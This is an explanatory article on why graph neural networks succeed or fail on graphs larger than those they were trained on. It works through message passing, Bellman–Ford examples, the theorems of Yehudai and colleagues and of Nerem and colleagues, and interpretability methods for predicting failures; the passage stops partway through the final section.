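# What failures on larger graphs reveal about the algorithms neural networks learn

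## How graph networks compute, and what a test on larger graphs asks

A graph neural network takes as input a graph, which is a collection of points (nodes) and the links between them. Molecules, road maps and social networks all have this form, and they vary widely in size. Yehudai, Fetaya and colleagues (2021) note in *From Local Structures to Size Generalization in Graph Neural Networks* that molecules range from a few atoms to proteins with thousands of nodes, and social networks from dozens of nodes to billions. The same network can run on graphs of all these sizes without changing its weights, so it makes sense to train it on small graphs, where correct answers are easier to get, and then use it on large ones. Size generalization means staying accurate on graphs larger than any in the training data.

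Networks often fail tests on larger graphs. A network may solve nearly every small case but fail on graphs that are larger or just built differently. Such a failure is some evidence about what the network learned from the small graphs, though the strength of that evidence depends on what else could have caused the failure. A harder question is whether someone who had studied the network's inner workings could have predicted, before the test, which graphs it would fail on.

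### Graphs and message passing

A graph consists of nodes and edges, and each edge joins two nodes. An edge may carry a number called its weight, which on a road map would be the length of the road. Two nodes joined by an edge are neighbours, and a node's degree is the number of edges it has. A path is a chain of edges from one node to another. The distance between two nodes is the smallest number of edges on any path between them, ignoring weights, and the diameter of a graph is the largest distance between any two connected nodes. Graphs with the same number of nodes can have very different diameters. A thousand nodes joined in a single row have a diameter of 999, but the diameter falls to 1 if every pair is joined by an edge.

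Much of the experimental work uses Erdős–Rényi random graphs, in which each possible edge between n nodes is present independently with probability p. The average degree is about np. If p stays at 0.5 while n grows from 20 to 200, the average degree rises from about 10 to about 100, so the test changes a node's immediate surroundings as well as the size of the graph. If experimenters instead lower p to keep np at 5, a typical node has about as many neighbours as before. Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, took the second approach for one series of test graphs with 100, 500 and 1,000 nodes.

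Most of the graph networks in this literature are message-passing networks. Each node has a state, a list of numbers, which at the start encodes whatever the problem supplies about that node (for instance, whether it is the starting point of a route). The network then updates all the states in parallel, layer by layer. Write hₜ(v) for the state of node v after layer t, w(u,v) for the weight of the edge between u and v, and N(v) for the neighbours of v. One layer computes

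hₜ(v) = UPDATE( hₜ₋₁(v), AGG { MESSAGE( hₜ₋₁(u), w(u,v) ) : u in N(v) } ).

MESSAGE and UPDATE are usually small neural networks with trained weights. AGG, the aggregation, combines the neighbours' messages into one. Its result must not depend on the order of the neighbours, because a graph doesn't put them in any order. The usual choices are the sum, mean, minimum and maximum. For tasks that need a single answer about the whole graph, such as its number of edges, the network also needs an operation called the readout. *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* (Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2026) defines the readout as a function of the final states of all the nodes.

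Every node uses the same MESSAGE and UPDATE functions, so the number of weights does not depend on the graph. A network trained on 20-node graphs will therefore produce an output for a graph of any size, but nothing described so far guarantees that the output is correct.

The choice of aggregation determines how a node's state responds to its degree. Suppose a node has three neighbours, whose messages are 2, 2 and 5. The sum is 9, the mean 3, the minimum 2 and the maximum 5. If three more neighbours send the same messages, the sum doubles to 18 while the mean, minimum and maximum stay the same. If the three new messages are all 5 instead, the sum becomes 24 and the mean 4, but the minimum and maximum still don't change. On graphs with higher degrees than the training graphs, sum aggregation can therefore give the UPDATE function inputs of a magnitude that never occurred in training.

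Information travels one edge per layer, so after t layers a node's state can depend only on nodes at most t edges away. Even within that range, the network doesn't capture everything. Yehudai and colleagues use the term d-pattern for the information about a node's surroundings that a network with d layers can capture. For d = 1 and nodes with identical features, the d-pattern is the node's degree.

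### Two algorithms and a four-node example

Breadth-first search finds the nodes reachable from a given source. Each node has a single bit, which starts at 1 for the source and 0 for all others. At each step, a node's bit becomes 1 if any neighbour's bit is 1, and a bit that is 1 stays 1. After t steps, the nodes whose bit is 1 are exactly those within t edges of the source. In terms of the formula above, this is message passing with maximum aggregation over bits.

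Bellman–Ford, an algorithm from the 1950s, finds the shortest distances from a source when edges have weights. The source starts at 0 and every other node at infinity (in practice, some very large number). Each step then replaces the distance d of every node v by

dₜ(v) = min( dₜ₋₁(v), min over u in N(v) of [ dₜ₋₁(u) + w(u,v) ] ).

A node keeps its old distance unless the route through some neighbour is shorter. After K steps, the distance at node v is the length of the shortest path from the source to v that has at most K edges. If no weight is negative, a shortest path in a graph with n nodes never needs more than n − 1 edges, so n − 1 steps suffice. The algorithm can stop sooner if a step changes no distances.

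Each step of the algorithm closely resembles a network layer. The message is an addition, the aggregation is a minimum, and the update keeps the smaller of that minimum and the node's old distance. Nerem and colleagues simplify this further by giving each node an edge to itself of weight zero. The old distance then becomes one more message, and the update no longer needs a separate comparison. Researchers call this fit between an architecture and an algorithm "algorithmic alignment". They hope that a network with a matching structure will learn the algorithm and therefore, like the algorithm, work on graphs of any size.

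An example graph has four nodes, s, a, b and c, with s as the source. Its edges are s–a with weight 2, s–b with weight 5, a–b with weight 1 and b–c with weight 2. Bellman–Ford runs on it as follows.

| Distance after | s | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the start | 0 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| 1 step | 0 | 2 | 5 | ∞ |
| 2 steps | 0 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| 3 steps | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

In step 2 the distance of b drops from 5 to 3, because the path through a has length 2 + 1. In the same step c gets its first finite value, 7, which is calculated from b's distance at the end of step 1. Step 3 uses b's new distance and gives c the correct value, 3 + 2 = 5, and a fourth step would change nothing.

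A two-layer network that carries out the Bellman–Ford update perfectly in each layer outputs 7 for c. The rule is right, but the distance is wrong because the network is one layer short. The lowest-weight path to c is s–a–b–c, which has three edges, and the number of steps Bellman–Ford needs depends on the number of edges on the lowest-weight paths. The need for a third step is easy to miss because the graph's diameter is only 2, and breadth-first search can mark c as reachable in two steps.

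Whether the 7 counts as an error depends on the scoring. Nerem and colleagues trained a two-layer network to reproduce two steps of Bellman–Ford and scored it against the two-step values, so 7 is the correct output for c. *MINAR* (He, Jenne and colleagues, 2026) used the same training set-up and excluded every node more than two edges from the source from the score. Reading either score as accuracy on shortest paths in general would overestimate the network.

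Feeding the output back in lets the same two layers compute more steps. Nerem and colleagues ran their network three times in a row to cover six steps, and compared a version trained with a penalty that pushes unneeded weights towards zero with one trained without it. On graphs with 1,000 nodes, the version with the penalty had an average relative error of 0.0035 after one pass and 0.0041 after three. Without the penalty, the error grew about fivefold, from 0.0183 to 0.0951. Because an error that looks minor after one pass can grow this much over three, a test that needs only two steps is fairly weak evidence of how a network will perform on long paths.

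Even an exact implementation of an algorithm can have a maximum graph size. The Bellman–Ford construction in *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks* (2026) stores every variable, including node identifiers, in a fixed number of bits. With m bits, the graph can have at most 2ᵐ − 1 nodes, or 1,023 for ten bits. If a ten-bit network failed on a graph of 2,000 nodes, the cause would be limited storage, and the failure would not show whether the network had the right rule.

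### Why larger graphs can separate the candidates

Training constrains a network's outputs only on the training graphs, and any number of functions share those outputs. One rival to Bellman–Ford finds the path with the fewest edges and adds up its weights. On the four-node graph, this fewest-edges rule gives 2 for a, 5 for b and 7 for c, while two steps of Bellman–Ford give 2, 3 and 7. Both give the same wrong distance at c, so one has to look at b to tell whether the network was running a sound procedure that stopped early or one that does not compute shortest paths at all.

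On many small graphs, both of these give the same outputs as the full algorithm. In a tree, which is a connected graph without cycles, there is only one path between any two nodes, so the path with the fewest edges is also the one with the lowest total weight. If every node is also within two edges of the source, two steps of Bellman–Ford are enough. A network trained only on such shallow trees could reach perfect training accuracy by learning the full algorithm, its two-step version or the fewest-edges rule.

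An algorithm, though, is defined for graphs of every size, so each candidate rule gives an output for any graph, and the candidates differ on some graphs outside the training set. Tests on larger graphs run the network where the candidates disagree and check which of them its outputs match. A larger graph doesn't always separate the candidates. They all agree on a source with a thousand neighbours and no other edges, because that graph is a shallow tree. On a long row of nodes, the two-step version fails but the fewest-edges rule is still correct. The fewest-edges rule does fail on the triangle s, a, b from the example, which is smaller than many training graphs.

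Machine-learning researchers call test inputs in distribution if they come from the same source as the training data, and out of distribution otherwise. Yehudai and colleagues define the size problem as training on graphs from a distribution of small graphs and testing on graphs from a distribution of large ones, for a task that some graph network can solve at every size. Their simplest example is counting edges, where the degrees in any graph add up to twice the number of edges. Nerem and colleagues regard size generalization as an especially severe case of out-of-distribution testing, because no test graph could have appeared in training, and the usual statistical guarantees do not cover such a shift.

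An early experiment showed that networks that do equally well on small graphs can differ greatly on larger ones. In *Neural Execution of Graph Algorithms*, Veličković, Ying and colleagues (2019) trained networks to imitate breadth-first search and Bellman–Ford step by step, on graphs of 20 nodes from seven families that included trees, grids and Erdős–Rényi graphs. They meant the setup to resemble programming, where a programmer can check only small graphs by hand but still expects the finished program to work on large ones. On new graphs of 20 nodes, networks with mean aggregation and with maximum aggregation both got the final answer on reachability right in 100 per cent of cases. On graphs of 100 nodes, the network with maximum aggregation still scored 99.8 per cent, while the one with mean aggregation scored 21.4 per cent.

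The in-distribution score did not reveal this collapse. Veličković and colleagues note that all the graph networks in their comparison, including the one with mean aggregation, can learn the breadth-first update when it is the only task. They attribute the collapse to joint training, in which the network with mean aggregation used most of its capacity for shortest paths. A low score can therefore have causes other than an inability to learn the algorithm, such as joint training or too few layers.

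High scores also need careful interpretation. He and colleagues also trained a single network on shortest paths and reachability together, and it classified reachability with an accuracy of 1.00 on randomly generated graphs much larger than those in training. When they examined its weights, they found that it checked whether its own estimate of the distance was small enough, rather than carrying out a separate breadth-first search. The large out-of-distribution test had not revealed this shortcut, a rule that gives right answers without carrying out the intended algorithm.

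Tasks with a known correct algorithm are better suited than most to working out what a network has learned. As Yehudai and colleagues point out, labelling large graphs for training can mean solving large and hard optimisation problems, whereas Bellman–Ford quickly computes the correct distances for a big graph. It also gives the correct value at every node after every step, so researchers can check a network's intermediate states as well as its final output. They can build graphs with chosen properties, such as a lowest-weight path of exactly three edges, and work out beforehand what each candidate rule would give. If the architecture can express the algorithm, a failure cannot be due to the task being impossible. This condition needs checking for each task, since Wittig and colleagues prove that standard message-passing networks cannot learn some graph algorithms at all. Finding shortest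 paths in an ordinary graph doesn't require a neural network, as Wittig and colleagues acknowledge. They use the classical algorithms as a controlled setting for studying what networks learn and do not aim to replace the classical solvers.

### Circuits, ablations, probes and forecasts

Scores on larger graphs give evidence, based on a network's outputs, about which algorithm it has learned. Mechanistic interpretability addresses the same question by studying how the network's internal parts produce its behaviour.

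A circuit is a small subset of a network's connections that reproduces a given behaviour on its own. To find one, He and colleagues treat the network as a graph (separate from the graph it receives as input), with neurons as nodes and connections as edges, and estimate how much each connection contributes to the output. They then test whether the selected connections reproduce the behaviour on their own, and whether the network fails to reproduce it without them.

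Ablation means removing or neutralising part of a network to see how its output changes. If silencing a neuron makes the distances wrong, that neuron had a causal role in producing them. The test shows this only for the inputs the researcher tried, so an ablation on small graphs doesn't show what the same neuron does on large ones.

A probe is a small separate model that researchers train to read some quantity from a network's hidden states, such as the distance a node should have after two steps. If the probe succeeds, the hidden states contain that information, but the network may not use it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) therefore lists as a limit of probes that they detect correlations rather than causes.

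All of these tools can help explain a failure after it has happened, but such explanations are easy to produce. For example, both Bellman–Ford stopping a step early and the fewest-edges rule would explain the output 7 for node c. A researcher who already knows which graphs went wrong can also keep searching until some component seems responsible.

A forecast about unseen graphs must be made before the network runs on them. Suppose a researcher has inspected the two-layer network and found two exact Bellman–Ford updates. She can predict that it will be correct on graphs where the source has a cheapest path of at most two edges to every node, and that on other graphs some of its distances will be too large and none too small. For the four-node graph, she can also predict which node will get a wrong distance and what that distance will be. If she had found the fewest-edges rule instead, she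 would have predicted errors on the triangle but none on trees, provided the network had enough layers for their depth. Vaguer forecasts, such as that accuracy will drop, are easier to get right without understanding how the network works.

Sharkey and colleagues say the field aims to understand a network's decision-making, which they define as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve other practical goals. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, however, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) observe that researchers often test an interpretation by predicting what an intervention on the network will do, but rarely by predicting the network's outputs on new inputs. Li and colleagues would like something like the tolerances of an engineering instrument, which specify where it may fail.

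The researchers' own test case applies the same logic to strings of brackets instead of graphs. They trained 270 small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to classify the strings as valid or invalid. In the training data, checking whether a string has as many opening as closing brackets always gives the same answer as checking whether the brackets nest properly. Every network reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on data like the training data. On strings such as "))((", where the counts match but the brackets don't nest properly, some networks followed the counting rule and others the nesting rule. The task was to predict from a network's internals, before looking at such strings, which rule it would follow.

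Researchers have taken up the same aim with much larger language models. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) identifies the mechanism behind a model's correct answers on familiar inputs, then predicts whether its answer to an unfamiliar input will be correct by checking whether the same mechanism is at work. Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, have made this kind of prediction into a competition. Entrants get a mathematics problem that a model has solved and must judge whether the model will still succeed when the organisers vary the problem in specified ways. The organisers have so far tried two simple methods, both using the internals of one eight-billion-parameter model. The better method was right about 69 per cent of the time and the other about 58 per cent, where guessing would give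 50.

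## Proofs that small graphs leave the answer on large graphs open

A network's architecture limits which functions it can compute, but Yehudai and colleagues proved that these limits often do not rule out functions that fit small graphs and fail on larger ones. If large graphs contain local surroundings that small graphs lack, some setting of the weights gives a message-passing network no error on the small graphs and arbitrarily large error on the large ones. To prove this, they first work out what information about a node a network with d layers can capture, then show that a few extra layers let the network assign any output to any local surroundings.

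### What d layers can register

The proof describes a node's surroundings by its d-pattern, which is defined recursively. A node's 0-pattern is its starting feature, which comes from a finite list, such as a list of atom types. For d ≥ 1, the d-pattern consists of the node's own (d − 1)-pattern and, for each possible (d − 1)-pattern, the number of neighbours that have it. If all nodes start with the same feature, the 1-pattern is the node's degree, and the 2-pattern adds the number of neighbours of each degree.

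The four-node graph used earlier has the edges s–a, s–b, a–b and b–c. Without the weights and the mark on the source, its patterns are as follows.

| Node | 1-pattern | 2-pattern |
|---|---|---|
| s | degree 2 | degree 2, with neighbours of degree 2 and 3 |
| a | degree 2 | degree 2, with neighbours of degree 2 and 3 |
| b | degree 3 | degree 3, with neighbours of degree 1, 2 and 2 |
| c | degree 1 | degree 1, with one neighbour of degree 3 |

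Nodes s and a have the same d-pattern for every d, because the graph looks the same from both. Marking s as the source gives the two nodes different 0-patterns. Shortest-path problems need that mark. Wittig and colleagues prove that no standard message-passing network can approximate the distances from an unmarked source.

Nodes can share all their patterns even when their surroundings differ. Every node has degree 2 both in a ring of six nodes and in a pair of separate triangles. So do its neighbours, their neighbours, and so on, so a network cannot distinguish the ring from the triangles however many layers it has.

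Yehudai and colleagues prove in Theorem 4.2 that a d-layer network gives the same output to any two nodes with the same d-pattern. The proof is by induction on the layers. The first layer computes a node's state from its own feature and the unordered collection of its neighbours' features, which together make up its 1-pattern. If the states after d − 1 layers depend only on the (d − 1)-patterns, then the output of layer d depends only on the node's own (d − 1)-pattern and those of its neighbours, which together make up its d-pattern.

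Conversely, Theorem 4.3 shows that for any finite set of d-patterns from graphs with a maximum degree of N, and any choice of a number for each pattern, there is a network with d + 2 layers that outputs exactly those numbers. The construction represents each (d − 1)-pattern by a vector with a single 1 and 0s elsewhere, so summing the neighbours' vectors counts how many neighbours have each pattern. ReLU units, which output max(0, x), turn these counts into a new code. After d layers, every d-pattern has its own code. Two final layers, applied to each node separately, map each code to its chosen number.

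Such a network can be large. The theorem bounds its width (the number of units in a layer) by the larger of (N + 1)ᵈ times the number of features and twice the square root of the number of patterns. With one feature and a maximum degree of 20, the first term is 21 for one message-passing layer, 441 for two and 9,261 for three. Yehudai and colleagues regard the width as acceptable because networks in practice are usually shallow. However, the networks they trained had 64 units per layer. At two or three layers, the theorem doesn't establish whether networks of that width have this freedom, because it gives a width that is sufficient but may not be necessary.

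### From free outputs to wrong answers

Theorem 5.1 applies this to tasks with one numerical answer per graph. Suppose some d-layer network solves the task on graphs of every size, and every test graph contains at least one node whose d-pattern occurs in no training graph. Then there is a network with at most d + 3 layers that solves the task perfectly on the training graphs but has an arbitrarily large error on every test graph.

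The construction starts from the correct network and adds one number to each node's state. This number is 0 for patterns that occur in training and 1 for all others, and Theorem 4.3 guarantees that a network can compute it. The readout sums these numbers. The sum is 0 on a training graph, so the output is correct, but it is at least 1 on a test graph, and the last layer multiplies it by a constant large enough to make the output wrong.

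Counting edges shows how little this can take. The degrees in a graph add up to twice the number of edges, so a network can count edges by giving each node of degree k the output k/2 and summing over the nodes. Now give each node the output

k/2 + M · max(0, k − 3).

On graphs where no node has a degree above 3, the second term is 0 and the count is right for any value of M, so no test on these graphs can reveal the error. A graph with 100 nodes of degree 6 has 300 edges, but each node adds 3M to the total. With M = 10, the network returns 3,300 instead of 300, and one extra ReLU unit causes the whole error.

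For tasks with an answer at each node, the new patterns can appear in training as long as they are rare. Theorem 5.2 shows that, for a set of patterns that is rare on the small graphs and common on the large ones, there is a network with at most d + 2 layers that is wrong on exactly those patterns. If nodes of degree above 20 make up 1 per cent of the training nodes and 70 per cent of the test nodes, some network is 99 per cent accurate on the training nodes and 30 per cent accurate on the test nodes. A training score slightly below perfect is therefore compatible with even more errors on large graphs than a perfect one.

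Ordinary ways of making graphs larger satisfy these conditions. In Erdős–Rényi graphs with p fixed at 0.3, most degrees lie between 270 and 330 at 1,000 nodes and between 560 and 640 at 2,000, so the ranges don't overlap. In networks that grow by preferential attachment, where new nodes tend to link to nodes that already have many links, the highest degree rises with size. Yehudai and colleagues compared the most common 2-patterns in the smallest half of the graphs with those in the largest tenth, for each of seven real collections. The distance between the two distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap, was 0.99 or 1 for the three collections of social networks and between 0.15 and 0.48 for the four from molecular biology.

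A partial converse follows from Theorem 4.2 when the large graphs contain no new patterns. Suppose a d-layer network can solve a node-level task, so that the right answer depends only on the d-pattern. Any other d-layer network that is right on every pattern in the small graphs must then be right on these large graphs too. This doesn't guarantee correct answers about whole graphs, because a sum over nodes grows with the graph, and any layers after the sum can receive inputs whose magnitude is outside the training range.

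### Counting edges with two weights

The bad networks in these theorems are built by hand. A smaller version of edge counting makes it possible to follow what training itself does. Every node starts with the number 1, and a single linear layer gives a node of degree k the output a + c·k. Summing over the nodes gives

a · n + c · 2|E|,

where n is the number of nodes and |E| the number of edges. The rule that works on all graphs is a = 0 and c = 0.5.

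If every training graph is 3-regular, meaning every node has degree 3, then 2|E| = 3n and the correct answer is 1.5n. The network fits the training data perfectly whenever a + 3c = 1.5. Adding more 3-regular graphs, even much larger ones, doesn't narrow down the possible values of a and c. One solution multiplies the number of nodes by 1.5 without using the edges. Another has the smallest L2 norm, meaning the smallest sum of squared weights.

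| Rule | a | c | 3-regular, 100 nodes (150 edges) | 6-regular, 100 nodes (300 edges) | Four-node graph (4 edges) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rule | 0 | 0.5 | 150 | 300 | 4 |
| Node counter | 1.5 | 0 | 150 | 150 | 6 |
| Least L2 norm | 0.15 | 0.45 | 150 | 285 | 4.2 |

For any rule that fits the training data, the error on a new graph is (1 − 2c)(1.5n − |E|). Someone who has read c from the network can therefore predict its error on any graph before testing it. Size alone does not determine the error. All the rules are exactly right on a 3-regular graph with a million nodes, but two of the three are wrong on the four-node graph, which has an average degree of 2.

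Yehudai and colleagues analyse a similar case in an appendix, with three weights instead of two. One weight multiplies the node's own feature, another multiplies the neighbours' features, and the third is a constant term. Since every feature is 1, the first and third always appear as a sum, which corresponds to a in this example. Their training graphs needn't be regular, as long as they all have the same ratio of nodes to edges.

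They show that, with probability 1 over the random starting weights, gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights in small steps to reduce error, reaches a rule that does not generalize. With small enough steps, it ends at the perfect fit closest to where it started. The two-weight case shows why this fit is almost never the true rule. On 3-regular graphs, c has three times the effect of a, so every step changes c by three times as much as a. A network that starts at a = 0.5 and c = −0.2 ends at a = 0.66 and c = 0.28, and counts 234 edges in the 6-regular graph. Only starting points with c exactly equal to 0.5 + 3a lead to the true rule, and a random draw lands on that line with probability 0.

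The failure that occurs "with probability 1" is a failure to find the exact rule, and the resulting error can be small. Gradient descent started from zero reaches the least-L2-norm fit, which misses 5 per cent of the edges on 6-regular graphs and never more than 10 per cent on regular graphs of higher degree. The error also depends on how the network is parametrised. With the three weights used in the appendix, the least-L2-norm fit gives about 273 edges, compared with 285 for the two-weight version. Both versions can compute the same functions, so knowing what an architecture can express isn't enough to predict the error.

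In the appendix, Yehudai and colleagues also argue that simple regularization, meaning a penalty on large weights during training, will not help, because in general the true rule does not have the least L2 norm or the least L1 norm (the sum of the absolute values of the weights). This is too pessimistic for L1. As they note, the true rule does have the least L1 norm if twice the number of edges exceeds the number of nodes, which holds for every connected graph with at least three nodes. On 3-regular training graphs, the true rule has an L1 norm of 0.5, against 0.6 for the least-L2-norm fit and 1.5 for the node counter, so a weak L1 penalty would steer training towards the true rule. The penalty would favour the node counter only on very sparse graphs, with an average degree below 1.

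More varied training graphs also help. Including 4-regular graphs adds a second condition, a + 4c = 2, and only the true rule satisfies both. Yehudai and colleagues point out that any training set with different ratios of nodes to edges rules out every other solution for the linear network. Such a set doesn't guarantee this for networks with ReLU units, because they can add a term such as M · max(0, k − 4), which is still 0 on every training graph.

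### What gradient descent finds

Theorems 5.1 and 5.2 show only that bad weights exist. Very flexible models nearly always have such weights, and training may never reach them. Training does not encourage a network to develop a response to patterns it never sees, but it also does nothing to remove one that is already there. In the edge-counting example, M has no effect on any training output, so it keeps its starting value unless a penalty shrinks it. Apart from the linear case, Yehudai and colleagues rely on experiments, in which trained networks did tend to fail where the patterns differed.

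In *Graph Neural Networks Use Graphs When They Shouldn't*, Bechler-Speicher, Amos and colleagues (2023) prove that gradient descent can produce a network that uses edges even when they are irrelevant. They consider a one-layer linear network that sorts graphs into two classes, where the correct class depends only on the sum of the node features. The network could ignore the edges by setting the weights on the neighbours' features to zero, but on r-regular training graphs, gradient descent makes these weights r times the weights on the node's own features. The least-L2-norm edge counter has the same alignment, since its neighbour weight, 0.45, is three times its own-feature weight, 0.15.

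As a result, the trained network weights a node of degree k by 1 + r·k, although the correct rule weights all nodes equally. After training on 5-regular graphs, the features of a node with five neighbours count 26 times as much as those of an isolated node. On a test graph with many isolated nodes, a few connected ones can determine the predicted class. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues use isolated nodes to prove that, for some pairs of training and test distributions, the error is at least a quarter even with unlimited training data.

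They also prove that a network trained on unlimited data from r-regular graphs makes no errors on regular graphs of any other degree. All nodes in such a graph have the same positive multiplier, so the sign of the sum, which determines the class, doesn't change.

This directly answers whether training finds bad weights when they exist, because every node in the new graphs has an unseen pattern and the same small network can hold bad weights. If v is a correct weight vector, a network with own-feature weights 3v and neighbour weights −0.4v acts like v on 5-regular graphs and like −v on 10-regular graphs, so it gets every class wrong on the 10-regular ones. Gradient descent does not reach these weights, so new patterns make failure possible but not certain. The same learned alignment is also harmless for one task and harmful for another, because a total that is 5 per cent too low makes an edge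 count wrong but leaves a sign unchanged.

Bechler-Speicher and colleagues trained a network on 5-regular graphs. It scored 100 per cent on regular graphs of degree 10 and 15, but about 76 per cent on stars, in which one central node connects to all the others and receives by far the largest multiplier.

Their theorems assume a linear network, and no comparable result shows what gradient descent finds in the deeper networks people use. The positive guarantees of Wittig and colleagues also leave this question open, because they assume a network whose training loss, including a penalty term, is already low. Wittig and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that gradient descent will reach such a network.

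### Where the proofs stop

Yehudai and colleagues assume a finite set of possible node features and undirected edges without features. Their theorems therefore cover finding the nodes within d steps of a marked source, but not Bellman–Ford on weighted graphs. The construction behind Theorem 4.3 also requires sum aggregation. A network that uses only maximum aggregation can detect which states occur among a node's neighbours, but not how often each occurs. For one step of breadth-first search, where each state is a single bit, it can distinguish at most eight cases, because the node's own bit has two possible values and the set of its neighbours' bits has four. Small graphs can contain all eight, so nodes with more neighbours add no new cases.

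Another simplification is that a d-pattern counts as either seen or unseen. If no node in the training graphs has more than 20 neighbours, a node with 21 is as new as one with 2,000. Chuang and Jegelka (2022), in *Tree Mover's Distance*, describe the result of Yehudai and colleagues as a claim about a sufficiently large, unrestricted network, and expect more gradual changes in practice. They replace d-patterns with computation trees, which list a node's neighbours, then their neighbours, and so on to a fixed depth. The distance between two graphs is the smallest total change needed to turn the trees of one into the trees of the other. Node features can be continuous, which removes one of the earlier restrictions.

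Chuang and Jegelka prove that the difference between a network's outputs on two graphs is at most this distance times a constant. The constant is the product of the layers' maximum steepnesses, where a layer's steepness is how fast its output changes with its input. So an arbitrarily large error requires an arbitrarily steep layer. In the edge-counting example, raising M from 0 to 10 raises the steepness of the node function from 0.5 to 10.5. For a network with known weights, the bound limits how far its outputs on graphs close to the training graphs can differ from its outputs on the training graphs themselves.

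The bound is less informative about graphs that are much larger. The distance increases with every extra node, so the permitted error grows with size even if the new nodes look like the old ones. Chuang and Jegelka also tested whether the distance tracks actual drops in accuracy by sorting a collection of protein graphs into eight groups by size. The correlation between the distance and the drop in accuracy was 0.83 for networks trained on the smallest graphs and 0.97 for those trained on the largest. But with only seven other groups, ordered by size, almost any measure that grows with the difference in size would correlate with a drop that does the same.

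Some changes of size are harmless even though they replace every pattern. *On Transferring Transferability* (Levin, Ma and colleagues, 2025) treats a small input and a large one as equivalent if a chosen rule turns the first into the second. One such rule replaces each node with several identical copies. For example, four nodes that are all connected to each other form a 3-regular graph with 6 edges. Doubling every node gives a 6-regular graph with 8 nodes and 24 edges. Every node's degree is new, but the edge density 2|E|/n² is 0.75 in both graphs. A network that averages over neighbours and nodes gives the same output for both, which helps it estimate density but prevents it from counting edges.

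Levin and colleagues prove that carrying outputs over between sizes in this way amounts to continuity, meaning that the network must respect the chosen equivalence and give nearly equal outputs for nearly equivalent inputs. Several common architectures meet these conditions and others do not. *Looped GNNs Beyond Fixed Depth* (2026) lists other approaches to comparing graphs of different sizes, based on the limits of ever larger dense graphs, on geometric surfaces, and on limits that also cover sparse graphs.

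Such results compare the outputs of one fixed network at different sizes, and those outputs can agree across sizes and still be wrong. *On Sparse Graph Limits for Neural Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) therefore distinguishes this property, size transferability, from the size generalization that Yehudai and colleagues study. Size transferability leads to size generalization only if the network is also right on the small graphs and the correct answers themselves carry over between sizes.

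Wittig and colleagues' guarantee of success from a finite training set also doesn't cover edge counting. It requires training graphs that come close to every possible input, under a distance for which similar inputs have similar answers. No finite training set can do this if node degrees have no upper limit. Complete graphs, in which every pair of nodes has an edge, have a different degree at each size, so any two of them are at least some fixed distance apart. There are infinitely many of them, so a finite training set can't come close to them all. The requirement is sufficient for success but not necessary, since the two-weight network trained on 3-regular and 4-regular graphs learns to count the edges of every graph without meeting it.

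## Proofs that the right small graphs settle the answer

A network can fit its training graphs and still fail on larger ones because the training graphs leave some of its weights unconstrained. For shortest paths, a suitable architecture, a penalty on nonzero weights and a small set of chosen graphs can together constrain those weights. Nerem and colleagues (2026) prove that any network with minimum aggregation that minimises such a penalised loss must carry out K steps of Bellman–Ford. Those steps have a definite result on every graph, so minimising the loss on a few small graphs determines the network's outputs on graphs of all sizes.

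In their March 2025 preprint, Nerem and colleagues described these networks as implementing the Bellman–Ford algorithm exactly. The published wording is more accurate, because a network that performs two steps perfectly still gives node c of the four-node graph a distance of 7 instead of 5.

### Leaving only addition to learn

The choice of network comes from the idea of algorithmic alignment. In *What Can Neural Networks Reason About?* (2020), Keyulu Xu and colleagues argued that a network needs fewer examples to learn an algorithm if its structure matches the algorithm's, because its trained parts then have only simple functions to learn. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2021), Xu, Zhang and colleagues proved that along any straight line from the origin, the output of a two-layer ReLU network approaches a linear function once the input leaves the training range. A network that has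 learned to square numbers between 0 and 10 will therefore go wrong at 100, but one that has learned to add can stay right. They concluded that graph networks extrapolate well when the architecture or the input features already contain the nonlinear parts of the task.

The nonlinear step in Bellman–Ford is taking the minimum. If the aggregation does this, the message function only has to add a distance and an edge weight, which is a linear operation. With sum aggregation, the trained parts would have to recover the minimum from a sum. Even a learned function that continues linearly beyond the training data can have the wrong slope, so the training graphs have to determine the slope.

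### Eight graphs for five weights

Nerem and colleagues first show how this works for a network with one layer and five weights. Write x(u) for the distance that node u has at the start. The new distance of node v is

ReLU( c · min over u of ReLU( p · x(u) + q · w(u,v) + b₁ ) + b₂ ),

where u ranges over the neighbours of v and v itself, and the edge from v to itself has weight 0. With p = q = c = 1 and b₁ = b₂ = 0, this is one step of Bellman–Ford. So is p = q = 2 with c = 0.5, because only the products c·p and c·q matter.

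Eight graphs are enough to force both products to be 1. Four of them consist of a source, one other node and an edge of weight 2, 4, 6 or 8. The correct output at the other node is the weight of the edge. The network's output there is constant if the inner ReLU returns 0, or if the minimum is the large number that stands for the node's own infinite distance. Each of these two constants can be right for only one of the four weights, so for at least two weights w the output must be c·q·w + c·b₁ + b₂. This equals w at two different weights only if c·q = 1 and c·b₁ + b₂ = 0.

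The other four graphs have two edges and start one step into the algorithm. The middle node already has a distance of 10, 12, 14 or 16, and the last edge has weight 0, so the same argument gives c·p = 1.

Without these four graphs, p could be 2 while q and c are 1, and the network would double every distance it passes on. It would still be right on every one-edge graph, because the only finite distance it doubles there is the source's 0. The first step on the four-node graph would also be right, but the second would give 5 for node b and 12 for node c, where Bellman–Ford gives 3 and 7.

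The guarantee still holds approximately when the network makes small errors in training. If its output at every node of the eight graphs is within ε/20 of the correct value, then its output on any graph differs from the correct one-step distance by at most ε times that distance, plus ε. For example, if every training error is below 0.005, the network's output for a distance of 50 is guaranteed to be between 44.9 and 55.1.

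### K steps from a small set of graphs

The main theorem allows for much larger networks. They have L layers, where L is at least K, and the message and update functions in each layer are ReLU networks with m weight matrices of any width. The minimum applies separately to each number in the messages, and the update function also receives the node's old state. Such a network can have thousands of weights, and eight short paths can't pin them all down. Nerem and colleagues therefore add a penalty to the loss:

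average absolute error + η · (number of nonzero weights).

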